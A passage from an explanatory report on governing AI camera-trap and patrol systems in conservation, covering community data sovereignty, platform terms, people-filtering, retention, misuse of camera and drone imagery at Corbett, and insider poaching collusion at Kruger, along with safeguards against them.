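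Rangers shouldn't use a prediction to decide how to treat someone they meet. For a first, minor offence, such as setting a few snares for small game, they could remove the snares, explain the rule and record a warning instead of making an arrest. The long-lasting commons that Ostrom studied also tended to start with light penalties. Guns, commercial quantities of meat or an endangered animal would justify an immediate arrest. A village can't order state officers not to arrest people, so the wildlife agency would need to agree to this in writing. Warnings should also expire so that they don't become a permanent list of suspects.

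Incentives can undo such an agreement. After the disappointing result in Korup, the park's managers decided to retrain guards and pay them bonuses for arrests. Astaras and colleagues suggest rewarding a fall in gunshots as well. A guard who earns a bonus for each arrest has a reason to arrest people instead of warning them, and the easiest person to arrest in a high-risk cell is often someone carrying firewood home.

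## Controlling the data

Patrol plans change with the seasons, but the photos, sound recordings and ranger positions behind them can last for decades. Whoever has them later can put them to a *secondary use*, any purpose other than the one people agreed to when the system collected the data. A village might let researchers photograph leopards on a path and learn two years later that a wildlife agency is searching the same pictures for firewood collectors. Owning the pictures won't help the village much if others can copy them and the village can't delete them.

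### Four kinds of power over data

Legal ownership is a claim that a court can enforce. Physical possession means having the memory card, hard drive or server that contains the data. Administrator rights let the account holder decide who can log in and what they can see. The power to delete overlaps with these but is often incomplete, because erasing the main copy does not remove backups or photos already saved on phones.

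Suppose a village's agreement with a foundation makes the village the owner of every picture. The cameras send the pictures to a server that the foundation rents, the foundation's data manager is the only administrator, and the hosting company keeps backups for 90 days. Nobody in the village can open a picture until the manager creates a login. If the manager gives the wildlife agency a copy, the village may have a good legal complaint, but the agency will have the pictures while the case proceeds.

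Real terms can divide these powers in much the same way. ProtectedSeas' *M2 Terms* cover Marine Monitor, or M2, a shore-based radar system for tracking boats. People keep their ownership rights in whatever they upload, but they have little say over who uses it or whether it is kept. The upload becomes "Hosted Data", which M2 may delete and which is available to M2, to the owner of that particular system and to others with access to its data, including for internal development.

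On other platforms, control depends on who signed the contract. Under the privacy policy of EarthRanger's developer, Ai2 (2022), the organisation that entered into the user agreement controls the content people submit. If a foundation signed the agreement, it controls what village monitors submit, which can include their own movements because Ai2's *EarthRanger* phone app automatically sends the user's position to the site's live map.

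### The OCAP and CARE principles

First Nations in Canada were already separating ownership of data from possession in 1998, when a First Nations committee overseeing a national health survey developed the OCAP principles. The First Nations Information Governance Centre now holds the trademark. *Ownership* means that a community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns their personal information. *Control* covers every stage of research and data management that affects the community. *Access* gives the community a right to its data wherever they are held, and a say in who else sees them. *Possession* is physical control of the data, which the community can use to protect its ownership.

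The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 for Indigenous peoples worldwide. *Collective benefit* means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the data. *Authority to control* recognises their right to govern it. *Responsibility* requires outsiders who use the data to show how that use benefits Indigenous peoples and supports their self-determination. *Ethics* means that Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, from collection to reuse.

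Neither set comes with software settings. The table gives one way to translate them for a monitoring system.

| Principle | Setting or contract clause |
|---|---|
| Ownership | The community owns the raw data and everything made from them, including labels and risk maps |
| Control | A person the community appoints holds the main administrator account |
| Access | The community can export all its data at any time, without asking the supplier |
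| Possession | A full encrypted copy goes to a drive in the community's office every week |
| Collective benefit | The operator pays local people to check images and reports results in the local language |
| Authority to control | No new purpose, recipient or model takes effect without the community's approval |
| Responsibility | The operator logs every download and presents the log at a public meeting twice a year |
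| Ethics | Before each new use, the operator identifies who could come to harm, and the community may refuse |

OCAP is stricter than CARE about possession. A university could probably follow CARE while keeping a community's photos on its own server, as long as the community actually governed them, but OCAP suggests using a server the community controls. Both protect peoples and communities, but not an outsider such as a herder from the next valley. His right to see and correct what the cameras record about him needs its own clause.

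### What the main platforms offer

SMART gives communities a fairly wide choice about who holds their data. Scaling Series' *SMART* describes desktop, mobile and cloud versions, and the software can work offline. Mongabay's *SMART and well-connected reserve patrol data system adds communications capacity* (2017) reported that the networked version, SMART Connect, could run in the cloud or on a local server. The partnership has since announced free cloud hosting, according to WCS's *SMART Technology Transforms Conservation at Over 1000 of the Worlds Most Important*. A village using that service would not have to run a server, but someone else would hold its records.

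It is less clear who would be liable for a breach. Scaling Series explains that the SMART partnership has no legal status of its own and that one of its members usually hosts it. An agreement should therefore name the organisation that accepts liability and set out what happens if the host changes.

The merger into SERCA makes this more urgent, because SMART will disappear and its users will have to move their records. Mongabay reports that a bridge called Gundi has carried data between SMART and EarthRanger since 2023, and SERCA will have a desktop version. But a desktop program can still keep its data on a remote server, so before migrating, a community that stores its patrol records on its own computer should find out whether it can keep doing so.

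A community using EarthRanger needs to read the three documents listed in EarthRanger's *Legal and Privacy Policies Overview*: a licence agreement, a website privacy policy and a data privacy policy. It should attach dated copies to its own agreement with the funder or park, because Ai2 reserved the right to change its 2022 policy at any time and the community can't compare new terms with old ones without a copy of both.

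CyberTracker began in the 1990s as a way for expert trackers, including San hunters in the Kalahari, to record what they saw by tapping icons instead of writing. It also powers SMART's phone app, according to WCS's *SMART Partnership announces release of SMART Mobile*. CyberTracker stores users' data in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It may change where and how it hosts the data, but users can ask at any time where their data are. It keeps the data while an account is active, and for as long as its stated purposes and legal obligations require. A company on another continent can therefore hold the data Indigenous trackers collect, even though the tool was designed around their skills.

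CoMapeo, a mapping app that the nonprofit Awana Digital developed with Indigenous communities, stores records on users' phones and passes them directly to teammates' phones, so a group can work without a central server. But each phone may then contain a copy of the records that someone could steal or seize.

Tech Matters, a technology nonprofit, has adopted a set of commitments called the Better Deal for Data, which is a useful model for contract clauses. It claims no ownership of users' data, does not sell them, and will delete, correct or transfer them on request. These promises cover the people and organisations Tech Matters serves, but might not cover someone photographed by a customer's camera. A village copying the clauses should therefore extend them to everyone the system records.

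### What to record, and where to process it

A community can prevent images from being leaked or subpoenaed by not recording them in the first place. Before negotiating access rules, it can turn off sound and video, point cameras low enough to catch a leopard but not a face, and schedule them for the hours when the animals are active and people are at home. These limits mean the cameras will miss some things. If poachers also work at night, the schedule loses little evidence of them, but a low camera makes them much harder to identify.

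The next choice is whether the camera, a local computer or a remote server analyses the images. A camera that analyses its own pictures, as the Indian tiger cameras do, can send an alert without sending everything else. It can also delete pictures of people immediately, but only if someone has set it to delete them from the memory card too.

Cloud services can run larger models and let reviewers in several places work together, but they also create copies of the data outside the community's control. When nobody needs an instant alert, a local computer may be the better compromise. *wildtag.ai* (Cowans, 2026) presents a free desktop program that detects animals, classifies species and organises human checking entirely offline. A small team can use it without programming or a subscription, but the village has to encrypt the laptop and keep a backup somewhere safe.

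### How Warddeken's rangers divided the work with AI

A community must also decide how much of the analysis to give to software. The Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area in northern Australia is a recent example. Its *Mayh* programme, named after the local word for animal, uses camera traps to learn how land management affects species that matter to the area's Indigenous owners. Female (*daluk*) and male (*bininj*) rangers do the work.

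Warddeken Land Management, Charles Darwin University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied how to add AI to the programme and published the results as *Reimagining artificial intelligence applications for Indigenous-led community-based wildlife monitoring* in the journal *Conservation Science and Practice*. Morse (2026) reports in *Indigenous rangers play key role in critical wildlife monitoring* that they first consulted extensively about how to introduce the software and what safeguards it needed. Suzanna Nabulwad, a senior daluk ranger, said that consulting elders helps the rangers use technology "the right way on Country".

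The team then used MegaDetector, a model that detects animals in photos but does not identify their species, to process 1,572 hours of data that the rangers had collected.

| | Before | With MegaDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Images to review | 925,088 | 172,290 |
| Time to process them | 6 months | 2 months |
| Average work per fortnight | 52.6 hours | 41.8 hours |

The number of images fell by 81.4%, but the hours per fortnight fell by only about a fifth. This is probably partly because a person can dismiss a picture of waving grass in a second but needs longer to tell two small marsupials apart. The work also finished sooner, and if both fortnightly averages held throughout, the total fell from roughly 680 hours to 180.

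Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026) reports that rangers spent more of their time on land management and identifying species, and that they also documented language, ran workshops, and made posters, newsletters and videos about the results.

The programme could have automated more. *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (Washington State Magazine, 2026) describes a 2026 study, led by Washington State University and Google, in which a fully automated system reached nearly the same scientific conclusions as people did and cut the analysis from months or even a year to days. At Warddeken, people still verify the images. Cara Penton, who works for both Warddeken Land Management and the university, said the priority was to protect local voices, knowledge and jobs. The programme uses "strong data" to mean data that people have helped to collect, check and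 process. Nabulwad said that looking at the images makes the job more interesting. Full automation would have been faster, but it would have removed some of the work through which younger rangers learn about the animals.

The drop in images is solid evidence because it follows directly from the sorting. The change in hours comes from a before-and-after comparison in one programme, and rangers' growing digital skills may account for some of it. When a model sorts first, people who check only the images it kept can't find the animals it missed. A programme can estimate how many animals the model missed by having someone check a random sample of the discarded images.

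### Filtering out people

MegaDetector can also sort images into animals, people and vehicles, which is how the ranch in The Quoin's *Building an AI workflow for camera trap surveys* uses it. In Canada, a monitoring programme for the Mushkegowuk Council ran it on images from ten camera deployments to tag those showing people before seven observers started work, according to Biodiversity Pathways' *Report on the use of passive acoustic and remote camera monitoring*. Tagging an image doesn't delete it, so someone still has to decide what happens to the tagged images and who can open them.

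The filter will also miss some pictures of people. Suppose a season's cameras take 10,000 images of people, four each time someone passes, and the filter catches 95% of them. The 500 it misses stay among the animal pictures, where staff can see them, and could expose people on up to 500 of the 2,500 passes, or one in five. The misses are unlikely to be random. A filter trained mostly on people walking upright in daylight may do worse on someone who is crouching, half hidden by leaves or out before dawn, as people often are when they gather firewood or use the forest as a toilet. One picture is enough to do lasting harm if staff circulate it, as happened at Corbett.

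Lowering the score at which the filter flags a person would catch more of the 500, but it would also remove more pictures of animals. If the same cameras took 90,000 animal pictures and the stricter filter wrongly flagged 2% of them, the project would lose 1,800. That loss is usually worth accepting for a village that has promised not to photograph its residents.

A community should also test the filter on its own cameras instead of accepting the supplier's 95% figure. Volunteers could walk past the cameras in ordinary clothes, carrying ordinary loads. If the filter misses 10 of 200 such pictures, the best estimate of the miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be from about 3% to 9%. In a season with 10,000 such pictures, the filter would then miss between about 300 and 900.

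Having fewer people view the images would reduce the exposure. Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026) offer automated identification as an alternative where privacy concerns limit the use of volunteers. This conflicts with the Warddeken approach, in which people look at the images because doing so has value. The two approaches can be combined if the filter runs first, most staff see only the images it has classed as animals, and anyone who finds a person in those images can remove the picture and record the error with a single button. Two reviewers chosen by the community, at least one of them a woman, could deal with the removed pictures.

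### Access levels and hidden locations

Different people need different amounts of detail. A funder can check most results from monthly totals. Village monitors need alerts and animal pictures, and the ranger on duty needs the exact location of an incident, but perhaps only until it is over. Developers sometimes need real data to fix a fault, which calls for a login that expires automatically.

EarthRanger supports much of this. According to its May 2026 support guide, administrators can combine individual permissions, such as the right to add a report of an arrest, into reusable sets. They can also limit users to reports of a certain kind within a set distance of their phone. The default distance is five nautical miles (about 9.3 km), which gives a circle of some 270 square kilometres, enough to take in several villages. A site that wants a smaller circle has to ask EarthRanger's support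 staff, so the developer controls that setting even where the village holds the account.

Other software can have access too. EarthRanger's administration guide (2021) explains how to connect camera traps and SMART using a long-lived token, a digital key that lets one program into another without a person logging in. When a partner leaves, the administrator has to cancel its tokens as well as remove its staff from the user list.

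Locations need protection even when a photo shows no people, because poachers could use a map of rhino sightings to find the animals. The photo platform Wildlife Insights restricts public downloads to protect sensitive species. Jungle Journal's *Privacy Policy* sets stricter rules for its wildlife app. The app's community map leaves out critically endangered species and listed poaching targets such as pangolins. For other species, it rounds the time of each sighting to the nearest hour and deletes the sighting after 48 hours. The app never uploads exact coordinates or photos to the map.

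Blurring the coordinates does not hide a location if the photo shows a recognisable hill or the camera is named "Chief's spring 2". A community should check file names, backgrounds and the hidden location data that many cameras save in their files. It may also want to hide sites that no list of species will cover, such as shrines and places where medicinal plants grow.

### How long to keep data

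A retention schedule should vary with the data. The periods below are suggestions.

| Data | Keep for | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Blank images | Until someone has checked a sample | Delete |
| People with no link to the agreed purpose | 7 days | Delete, including from backups |
| Evidence in a case | Until the case and any appeal end | Return or delete |
| Exact ranger positions | 90 days | Reduce to kilometres per map cell |
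| Animal pictures | Until the community next reviews the system | Renew or delete |

Poaching models need years of data on patrol effort to correct for where rangers walked. The number of kilometres patrolled in each grid cell is enough for this, without a record of where individual rangers stopped.

Deleting images quickly can also hurt the people in them. If rangers accuse a herder of poaching, he may need the photo that shows him with his cattle, so anyone the system has recorded should be able to ask the operator to keep an image.

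Delaying publication is different from deleting data. According to Wildlife Insights' *Customize how you share data*, a project can embargo its data for up to 48 months, counted for each camera deployment from its first upload. Under the longest embargo, pictures from a deployment first uploaded in January 2027 would become public in January 2031. A project that needs its data to stay private has to apply.

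### Rights over trained models

Deleting data may not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. If a village withdraws photos that a developer used to train a species-recognition model, the only certain way to remove their influence is to retrain the model without them, and few developers would do that for one village.

Under Wildlife Insights' terms, contributors still own their data and can remove them. Wildlife Insights may also use non-personal information, alone or with outside partners, to develop image-recognition models for conservation, and the partners may use it only for that purpose. But "conservation" is broad and could include developing a better detector of people in parks.

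The division between personal and other data is also hard to apply in a forest. Rainforest Connection's *Privacy Policy* covers personal data and research data, and gives audio recordings as an example of research data. A recording of birds that also picks up two women talking beside a stream belongs in both categories.

Before the first upload, the agreement should therefore settle:

- whether anyone may train a model on the data at all
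- which tasks the model may perform, with the detection or recognition of people as a separate permission
- whether the community gets a free copy that works offline
- whether the developer may sell the model or pass it on

Models often do poorly on animals they have rarely seen, so a village whose forest contains unusual species may need to share some pictures, rather than refuse all requests, to get a tool that works there. It could reasonably share pictures of tree-rats and withhold any that show footpaths.

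### When the project ends

Projects tend to end when their funding does, and by then the staff who know the passwords may have left. The agreement should set a date, perhaps 60 days after the last payment, by which the operator must hand over everything in a format that other programs can read. Cowans's program, for instance, exports to Camtrap DP, a common standard for camera-trap data. The community should open and check a few of the files before anyone deletes the originals.

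After that, the operator deletes its copies, tells partners to delete theirs, lets the backups expire and states in writing what it couldn't erase, such as trained models or evidence that a court holds. The community takes over or closes the administrator account. A copy may still survive on somebody's laptop, which is another reason to limit downloads from the beginning.

### Open data and the Indigenous reply

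Many ecologists would find this much control excessive. One village's cameras can show that leopards have disappeared from a valley, but researchers need pooled records to tell whether the animals are declining across the region or have just moved. Sharing data also lets other researchers check a result and saves them from repeating a survey someone has already paid for. Rony García of the Wildlife Conservation Society in Guatemala told Mongabay that everyone in his field collects a lot of data but very few people analyse it, so "the intelligence is being lost".

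Australian projects share camera-trap data widely. *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* (Sharma and Zhao, 2026) explains how to download photos of feral cats and pigs from the Atlas of Living Australia, a national database with more than 180 million records and free registration, and run Google's species model on them. *From hard drives to conservation outcomes* (Morris, 2026) describes another Australian project, WildObs, which is sharing camera-trap data that might otherwise stay on hard drives.

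Indigenous critics mostly object to who makes decisions about data, not to sharing it. Mongabay's *AI-centered conservation efforts can only be ethical if Indigenous people help lead* (2026) defines Indigenous digital sovereignty as a nation's right to govern the collection, ownership and application of its own data. The director of the body behind WildObs called it infrastructure "designed with researchers, for researchers", according to ARDC's *New WildObs Paper Highlights Challenges and Opportunities in Camera Trap Research*. That suits a research tool, but it gives the people who live among the cameras no obvious role. Some knowledge may not belong in a database under any licence. Horseherder, a Navajo activist, told Mongabay (2026) that Indigenous knowledge, built on thousands of years of observation, is not data to be harvested.

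The disagreement is sharper because monitoring data now support markets in which companies pay for protecting nature. A community that gives its records away may be providing free evidence for someone else's credits. Ducros, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Indigenous data in nature markets*, propose an "Indigenous data economy" that would go beyond sovereignty over data.

CARE is meant to work alongside the FAIR principles of open science, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR allows conditions on access, so the two conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest. A village can publish yearly counts by species for a large area, and a description of its full data so that researchers know the data exist. Researchers who need more can apply for access, or send their analysis program to run on the village's computer and receive only the results.

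Asking a council for access is slower than downloading the data, and some useful studies won't happen because a council said no or never answered. That would be a poor reason to lose a study of feral pigs in Queensland. But the delay is worth it for photos taken on the path to a village's only spring, because nobody can take back a photo once it is published, and researchers can ask again next year.

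## Misuse and refusal by rangers and village monitors

The system's users, rangers and village monitors, are best placed to leak such a photo because their work requires them to open it. They want to keep their jobs, get home safely and stay on good terms with their relatives, and a few want money, or power over the people in the pictures. Some misuse the system by turning it to a purpose nobody agreed to. For example, a ranger might sell a rhino's position, which helps to kill it. Others refuse to cooperate with the system, for example by ignoring an alert or keeping quiet about what they saw. A monitor who won't report a neighbour for killing an antelope may be showing that the village doesn't accept the rule, which is worth knowing.

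### Cameras and drones at Corbett Tiger Reserve

The best-documented misuse took place at Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India. Trishant Simlai, a social scientist at Cambridge, spent 14 months there between October 2018 and December 2019 and interviewed 270 people from the surrounding villages, many of them women. He and Chris Sandbrook published the results in *The Gendered Forest* (2024). The study covers camera traps and drones in general, not AI.

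Women may gather firewood and grass in some areas at the edge of the forest, according to Mongabay's *Camera traps, drones meant for wildlife can spy on women* (2024). Many also go there to escape drunken or violent men, and to talk, smoke and sing together. In 2017 a wildlife camera photographed an autistic woman relieving herself in the forest. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reports that local men working as temporary forest staff circulated the picture to humiliate her marginalised community. People from her village then set fire to camera traps.

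Other misuse was more routine. Forest officials told Simlai they had used the wildlife cameras to report young couples, and some husbands regularly asked to see pictures of their wives. Several times during the study, someone deliberately flew a drone close to women of the Van Gujjar, a pastoralist community, as they carried firewood and grass home. The women dropped their loads and ran for cover. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the research, rangers did this to frighten women out of the forest, although they were gathering lawfully.

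Even when nobody was misusing the cameras, they changed how women behaved. Women sing while they work partly so that tigers and elephants hear them coming, but many fell silent when they saw a camera because they didn't know who might be watching or listening. To avoid the cameras, some went deeper into the forest, where thicker vegetation makes it easier to surprise an elephant. A tiger later killed one of the women Simlai had interviewed, though nobody has shown that a camera had kept her quiet that day.

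Saket Badola, the reserve's field director, called the allegations "absurd" in The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women*. He said the drones were for rescues and tracking wildlife, and that villagers had made no such complaint since the cameras arrived in 2006. Officials said they had nonetheless set up an investigation. Rajiv Bhartari, a former director of the reserve, doubted that anyone had installed cameras to watch people, but accepted that misuse of the images was always possible.

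Interviews are good evidence of what women fear and how they say they have changed their behaviour. They can't establish how often officials misuse images, and people who distrust the forest department may assume the worst about a drone that was following an elephant. The 2017 photo had also circulated before Simlai arrived, so he had to rely on other people's accounts of it. But officials' accounts of using wildlife cameras to report couples are more credible because they reflect badly on the officials themselves. In Mongabay India's *Trishant Simlai on challenging the exploitative nature of conservation surveillance* (2025), Simlai said that the press had sensationalised the study and that the paper never uses the word "spy". He also said the department tried to discredit him by alleging that he had broken the terms of his research permission. He replied that the permission covered a separate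 study of forest staff, and that he didn't need it to interview villagers outside the reserve.

Simlai then asked India's Supreme Court to order the creation of an expert committee to write national guidelines. *Wildlife Surveillance & Tribal Privacy* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that his petition argued that the government's technical guidance on wildlife monitoring does not cover notice, consent or removing people from the images. On 20 March 2026 the court closed the case without ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful. Its order, *Trishant Tapankumar Simlai versus State of Uttrakhand & Ors* (2026), allows him to send suggestions to the environment ministry but sets no deadline for a reply. The judges said it was undisputed that he had not yet approached the authorities, but Shrivastava reports that one of Simlai's lawyers told them he had done so and received no answer. The ministry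 does not appear to have published any response since.

AI would make some of this misuse easier. With an ordinary camera trap, someone has to collect the memory card and scroll through thousands of pictures to find a woman. Software that sorts people from animals puts her picture in a folder of people, and a networked camera can send it to a phone within a minute. Chhattisgarh state is testing AI cameras in Udanti-Sitanadi Tiger Reserve that send forest officials instant WhatsApp alerts about animals and "suspicious human activity", according to Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp alerts to flag wildlife movement, poaching as Chhattisgarh tests AI cameras* (2026). Forwarding a picture on WhatsApp takes seconds, and men shared the Corbett photo there, among other places.

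### Why residents don't report poachers

Refusal is harder to see than misuse because it leaves no picture. The closest evidence comes from research on human informants in north-west Namibia, where conservation groups recruited residents to report poaching. *Community-based conservation surveillance* (Schneider, Muntifering and Sullivan, 2025) draws on fieldwork from April 2018 to March 2019 in villages at the centre of the region's black rhino range. Schneider interviewed 48 residents with no ties to conservation groups, 22 rangers from the same communities and 11 senior conservationists. He spent days or months getting to know people before the interviews.

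The interviews contained 300 remarks about why people report poaching or keep quiet. Of these, 125 favoured reporting and 175 favoured silence. These are counts of remarks, not people, so they don't show that 42% of residents would report a poacher.

| Reasons to report | Remarks | Reasons to keep quiet | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is morally right | 55 | Community cohesion | 49 |
| Money and benefits | 38 | Reporting is immoral | 40 |
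| Better security | 12 | It destroys trust between neighbours | 19 |
| Coercion | 10 | It depends on the animal | 18 |
| Gaining scarce grazing or water | 7 | Fear of retribution | 17 |
| Trust in officials | 3 | Distrust of officials | 14 |
| | | Poverty and hunger | 14 |
| | | Conservation ignores local needs | 4 |

People rarely reported poaching. A senior manager told Schneider that between 2012 and 2018 the only arrests for rhino poaching in the area came when patrols caught someone in the act. People often said at first that they would report any wildlife crime, but laughed when he asked whether they would report a neighbour for killing an antelope. One farmer who had praised the rules later admitted that he and a friend would cook a springbok and "keep quiet about it". Many rangers also said they deliberately ignored hunters from their own community. People were more willing to report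 outsiders. One elderly woman said people could report someone who came from elsewhere to steal, and a local wildlife crime expert said informants might name people on the edge of a community but never those at its core.

Fear of retribution ranks only fifth among the reasons for not reporting, but people may have been afraid to mention it. A resident who reports a neighbour risks losing access to shared water and grazing. Some also feared witchcraft or being killed.

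Money did little to overcome these ties. One poster promised 1,000,000 Namibian dollars (about US$55,000) for information about rhino poaching, but under the small print, informants would receive only "a share", and only after a conviction. Rewards may also attract false reports. For example, a herder could benefit during a drought if the police removed a family that uses the same waterhole. Schneider and colleagues recommend relying less on rewards and informants and more on good relations with residents, even if this means tolerating some hunting of small game for food. They cite anecdotal signs that reporting has increased since 2019 or 2020, but it is unclear how reliable those reports are.

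With an AI camera, nobody has to decide to inform on a neighbour, because the camera takes the picture. But if the alert goes to one village monitor, an arrested man's family will know who passed it on. For serious offences, the monitor is probably safer if the system alerts the rangers automatically, under a rule the village has already approved and announced. For lesser offences, such as poaching a single springbok, the village can decide to have no alert.

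Ziegler (2023), in *Communication Technology Reshaping Environmental Institutions*, worked with local residents and security staff from several departments of Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Laikipia, Kenya, to explore how a possible anti-poaching phone hotline should be designed. The chapter's title includes the words "We See Things but We're Afraid to Call", which could also describe the Namibian villages. There was no hotline to test yet, so the study can't show whether one would increase reports or reduce reprisals. Ziegler also notes that residents of remote areas may face limited literacy, a shortage of phones and restrictive gender norms. A voice line would help people who can't read, but it wouldn't help a woman who has to borrow her husband's phone to complain about his friend.

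### Insiders at Kruger National Park

In South Africa's Kruger National Park, some staff have actively helped poachers. In September 2025 a court sentenced two former field rangers to 14 years each for killing a rhino in 2018, according to the National Prosecuting Authority's *Two former field rangers sentenced for rhino poaching-related offences* (2025). After tourists heard shots, the rangers claimed they had fired at an attacking elephant. Managers asked for the GPS coordinates of the shooting, which led to the investigation. In April 2026 the same court convicted a mechanic and two gate guards, whose job had been to keep poachers out, over a rhino killed in 2021, as Daily Maverick's *Kruger insiders convicted of rhino poaching in landmark Skukuza case* (2026) reports. At that time the trial of Rodney Landela, a former senior ranger accused of killing a rhino in 2016, was still unfinished.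 He says he was framed.

Convictions show that collusion happens, but not how common it is. Kruger's head ranger has said that bank statements connected 16 of the 18 field rangers in one section to syndicates, according to The Citizen's *War on rhino poaching*. The Citizen's *Good news for South Africa's rhino poaching fight, but alarm bells* reports that poachers killed 175 rhinos in the park in 2025, up from 88 the year before, and that the park dismissed seven ranger service employees. Investigators have linked failed polygraph tests to the surge, according to *16% decline in rhino poaching shows the impact of anti-poaching and anti-trafficking*, a statement from SANParks, the national parks agency. A failed polygraph is weak evidence against any one ranger, since honest people can fail the test.

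Ngwenya (2025), in *Poachers' partners*, interviewed four insiders, three of them anonymous, about how syndicates recruit. A mid-level manager said rangers borrow from loan sharks, who hold their identity books or bank cards as security, and that some then sell information to clear the debt. Syndicates also threaten families. When asked about the park's surveillance technology, the manager wondered what use it was if syndicates had infiltrated the people running it. These are a few people's accounts, but court cases support the general claim that insiders are involved.

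Live tracking makes a corrupt insider much more useful to a syndicate. If a rhino moves no more than 2 km in an hour and 10 km in a day, poachers would have to search about 13 square kilometres around an hour-old position and about 314 around a day-old one. A map such as EarthRanger's can also show where the patrols are, so one login could reveal both the rhino's location and how long the nearest rangers would need to reach it. The accounts of the two convictions don't mention a stolen login, so this danger is an inference from what syndicates already pay for.

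Hendrick Sithembiso, a former ranger trainer, told Ngwenya that rangers should work away from their home communities because they may end up chasing their own relatives there. That would weaken one source of pressure, but also the accountability to local people that Ostrom found in lasting commons. Village monitors can't move away, so their protection has to come from limits on what any one of them can see or do.

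### What each safeguard can catch

| Safeguard | Can catch or prevent | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Separating viewers from patrols | Guards browsing pictures of neighbours | A viewer who leaks |
| Access logs reviewed by outsiders | Odd searches, downloads and off-duty logins | Photos of a screen; shared passwords; conversation |
| Two-person approval | One bribed or threatened user | Two who collude; animals seen on patrol |
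| Drone rules with flight records | Flights over people or outside agreed areas | Private drones |
| Anonymous reporting | Conduct that no device records | Cases where people are too afraid to call |
| Independent complaints | Abuse that colleagues would cover up | Harm the victim never learns about |

Simlai told Mongabay India that even the lowest-ranking forest staff in India can open camera-trap data, and that many guards are friendly with men in the villages. It would be better if a few reviewers who never patrol opened the pictures and told the patrol only what it needs, such as "two men with a rifle, north gate". The community's own reviewers could do this if they have no other role in enforcement. Filtering people out of other images first reduces what can leak. Alerts should link to the photo behind a login instead of including it, because no access log records what happens to a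 picture once it is in a WhatsApp group.

The log should record who opened or downloaded each item, when, and for what stated reason. The reviewers should be outsiders, perhaps from a neighbouring community and an organisation that doesn't employ the rangers. If they find that someone looked up animals shortly before poachers killed them, they should treat the match as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of guilt, because honest users can match by chance. Suppose 30 honest users can open the rhino map, and each has a 40% chance of looking up a particular rhino on any given day. If poachers kill three rhinos, about two of those users will have looked up all three the day before by chance. The number will be higher if the rhinos lived in one section, because its rangers check them all. If requiring a reason before showing an exact position cut the 40% chance to 10%, the expected number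 of innocent matches would drop to 0.03, so restricting access also makes the log more informative.

Two-person approval suits access to the exact positions of rhinos and other animals that poachers target, but its value depends heavily on who the second person is. If the head ranger was right about that Kruger section, two rangers picked at random from its 18 would both have been corrupt 78% of the time. The second approver should therefore work in a different section or for a different organisation. In an emergency, one ranger could view a position alone, which would immediately notify the second approver and prompt a review the next day. Everyone else can use a map that is a day old, though even old positions reveal a favourite waterhole.

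Drones need rules about recording as well as flying. Singh and Walia (2026), in *India's Drone Framework Needs To Talk About Privacy*, point out that a drone can fly where the law permits while the people below don't know what it is recording. Each drone should have a visible number, and its operator should log the purpose and path of each flight, keep away from places where people gather firewood, and never use the drone to drive people out of the forest. The same rule for asking permission should apply in every village. Simlai alleges in The Independent that forest staff around Corbett ask the headman before flying over upper-caste villages but ask nobody in villages of Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy.

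Anonymous lines should accept reports about rangers as well as poachers. Someone outside the park should answer the calls, because a corrupt control room could pass a caller's information to the person they accused. In a small place, the details of a report may identify the caller even without a name or number, for example if only three people were at the waterhole. Staff should therefore remove such details before passing a report on. They should also check the report independently before anyone acts on it, because a herder could use a false accusation against a rival.

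### A complaints route outside the forest department

Badola told The Independent that villagers could complain to forest staff, their officers, the district administration or the police. The first two belong to the same department as the staff being accused. Simlai says that if a woman from one of the poorest communities complained to the department, officials would first ask what she was doing in the forest. Years without a complaint are therefore poor evidence that nothing happened.

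A usable complaint route would start with someone women already trust. At Corbett that might be the Ramnagar women's union, which invited Simlai to speak after his paper appeared. The union could take a spoken complaint and pass it to an independent body, such as the arbitration panel in the proposed priority order, without naming the woman to the department. Nobody should be able to use her complaint as evidence that she was trespassing.

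The panel needs the power to obtain access logs and flight records, suspend a user's account and order the operator to delete a picture. It also has to act quickly. If the system deletes pictures of people after seven days, the panel should be able to preserve the relevant one on the day the complaint arrives, with access limited to its members. The operator should keep the logs much longer than the pictures, perhaps two years, because a woman may not learn for months that her photo is circulating. Allegations of violence, such as those against ecoguards at Odzala-Kokoua in the Republic of Congo, need criminal investigators from outside the park as well.

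### The burden on rangers

Rangers could fairly object that they already risk their lives for modest pay and that these controls treat them as suspects. Mutual mistrust has badly damaged relations between staff and managers at Kruger, according to ENACT, a research programme on organised crime in Africa. The Institute for Security Studies' *Organised crime and corruption fuel Kruger Park rhino poaching* describes staff exposed to threats from gangs living among them. More logins and approvals could lower morale further, and a slow approval could delay a patrol while poachers get away.

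Some of these controls protect rangers, though. A ranger who can't look up a rhino's location without someone else's approval can truthfully tell a syndicate that, which gives it less reason to bribe or threaten them. A log can also clear someone who is under suspicion because of a polygraph or a rumour. These benefits depend on the design. Approval should be required only for the most sensitive data, and never for distress calls. Rangers should also be able to see any log entry that managers use against them and have a chance to explain it.

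Controls on data also do not reduce rangers' debts. An emergency loan fund that lets a ranger recover a bank card from a loan shark might prevent more leaks than another password, though nobody appears to have tested this. Kruger's spokesman told Ngwenya that rangers' pay is competitive and that budgets limit what the park can do. He also said labour law gives the park no basis for taking employees' phones, so a ban on phones during patrols, which Sithembiso favours, would need the staff's agreement. Staff are more likely to agree if the same logs and approvals apply to their managers, whose accounts usually show more of the park than rangers' accounts do.

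## Limiting what funders can demand

Outside reviewers, emergency loans and decent wages cost money, and many village projects depend on one or two distant funders. The proposed priority order keeps these funders from choosing camera sites or redirecting alerts. But funders seldom need to give such orders, because grant terms can produce much the same result.

### How a grant steers a system

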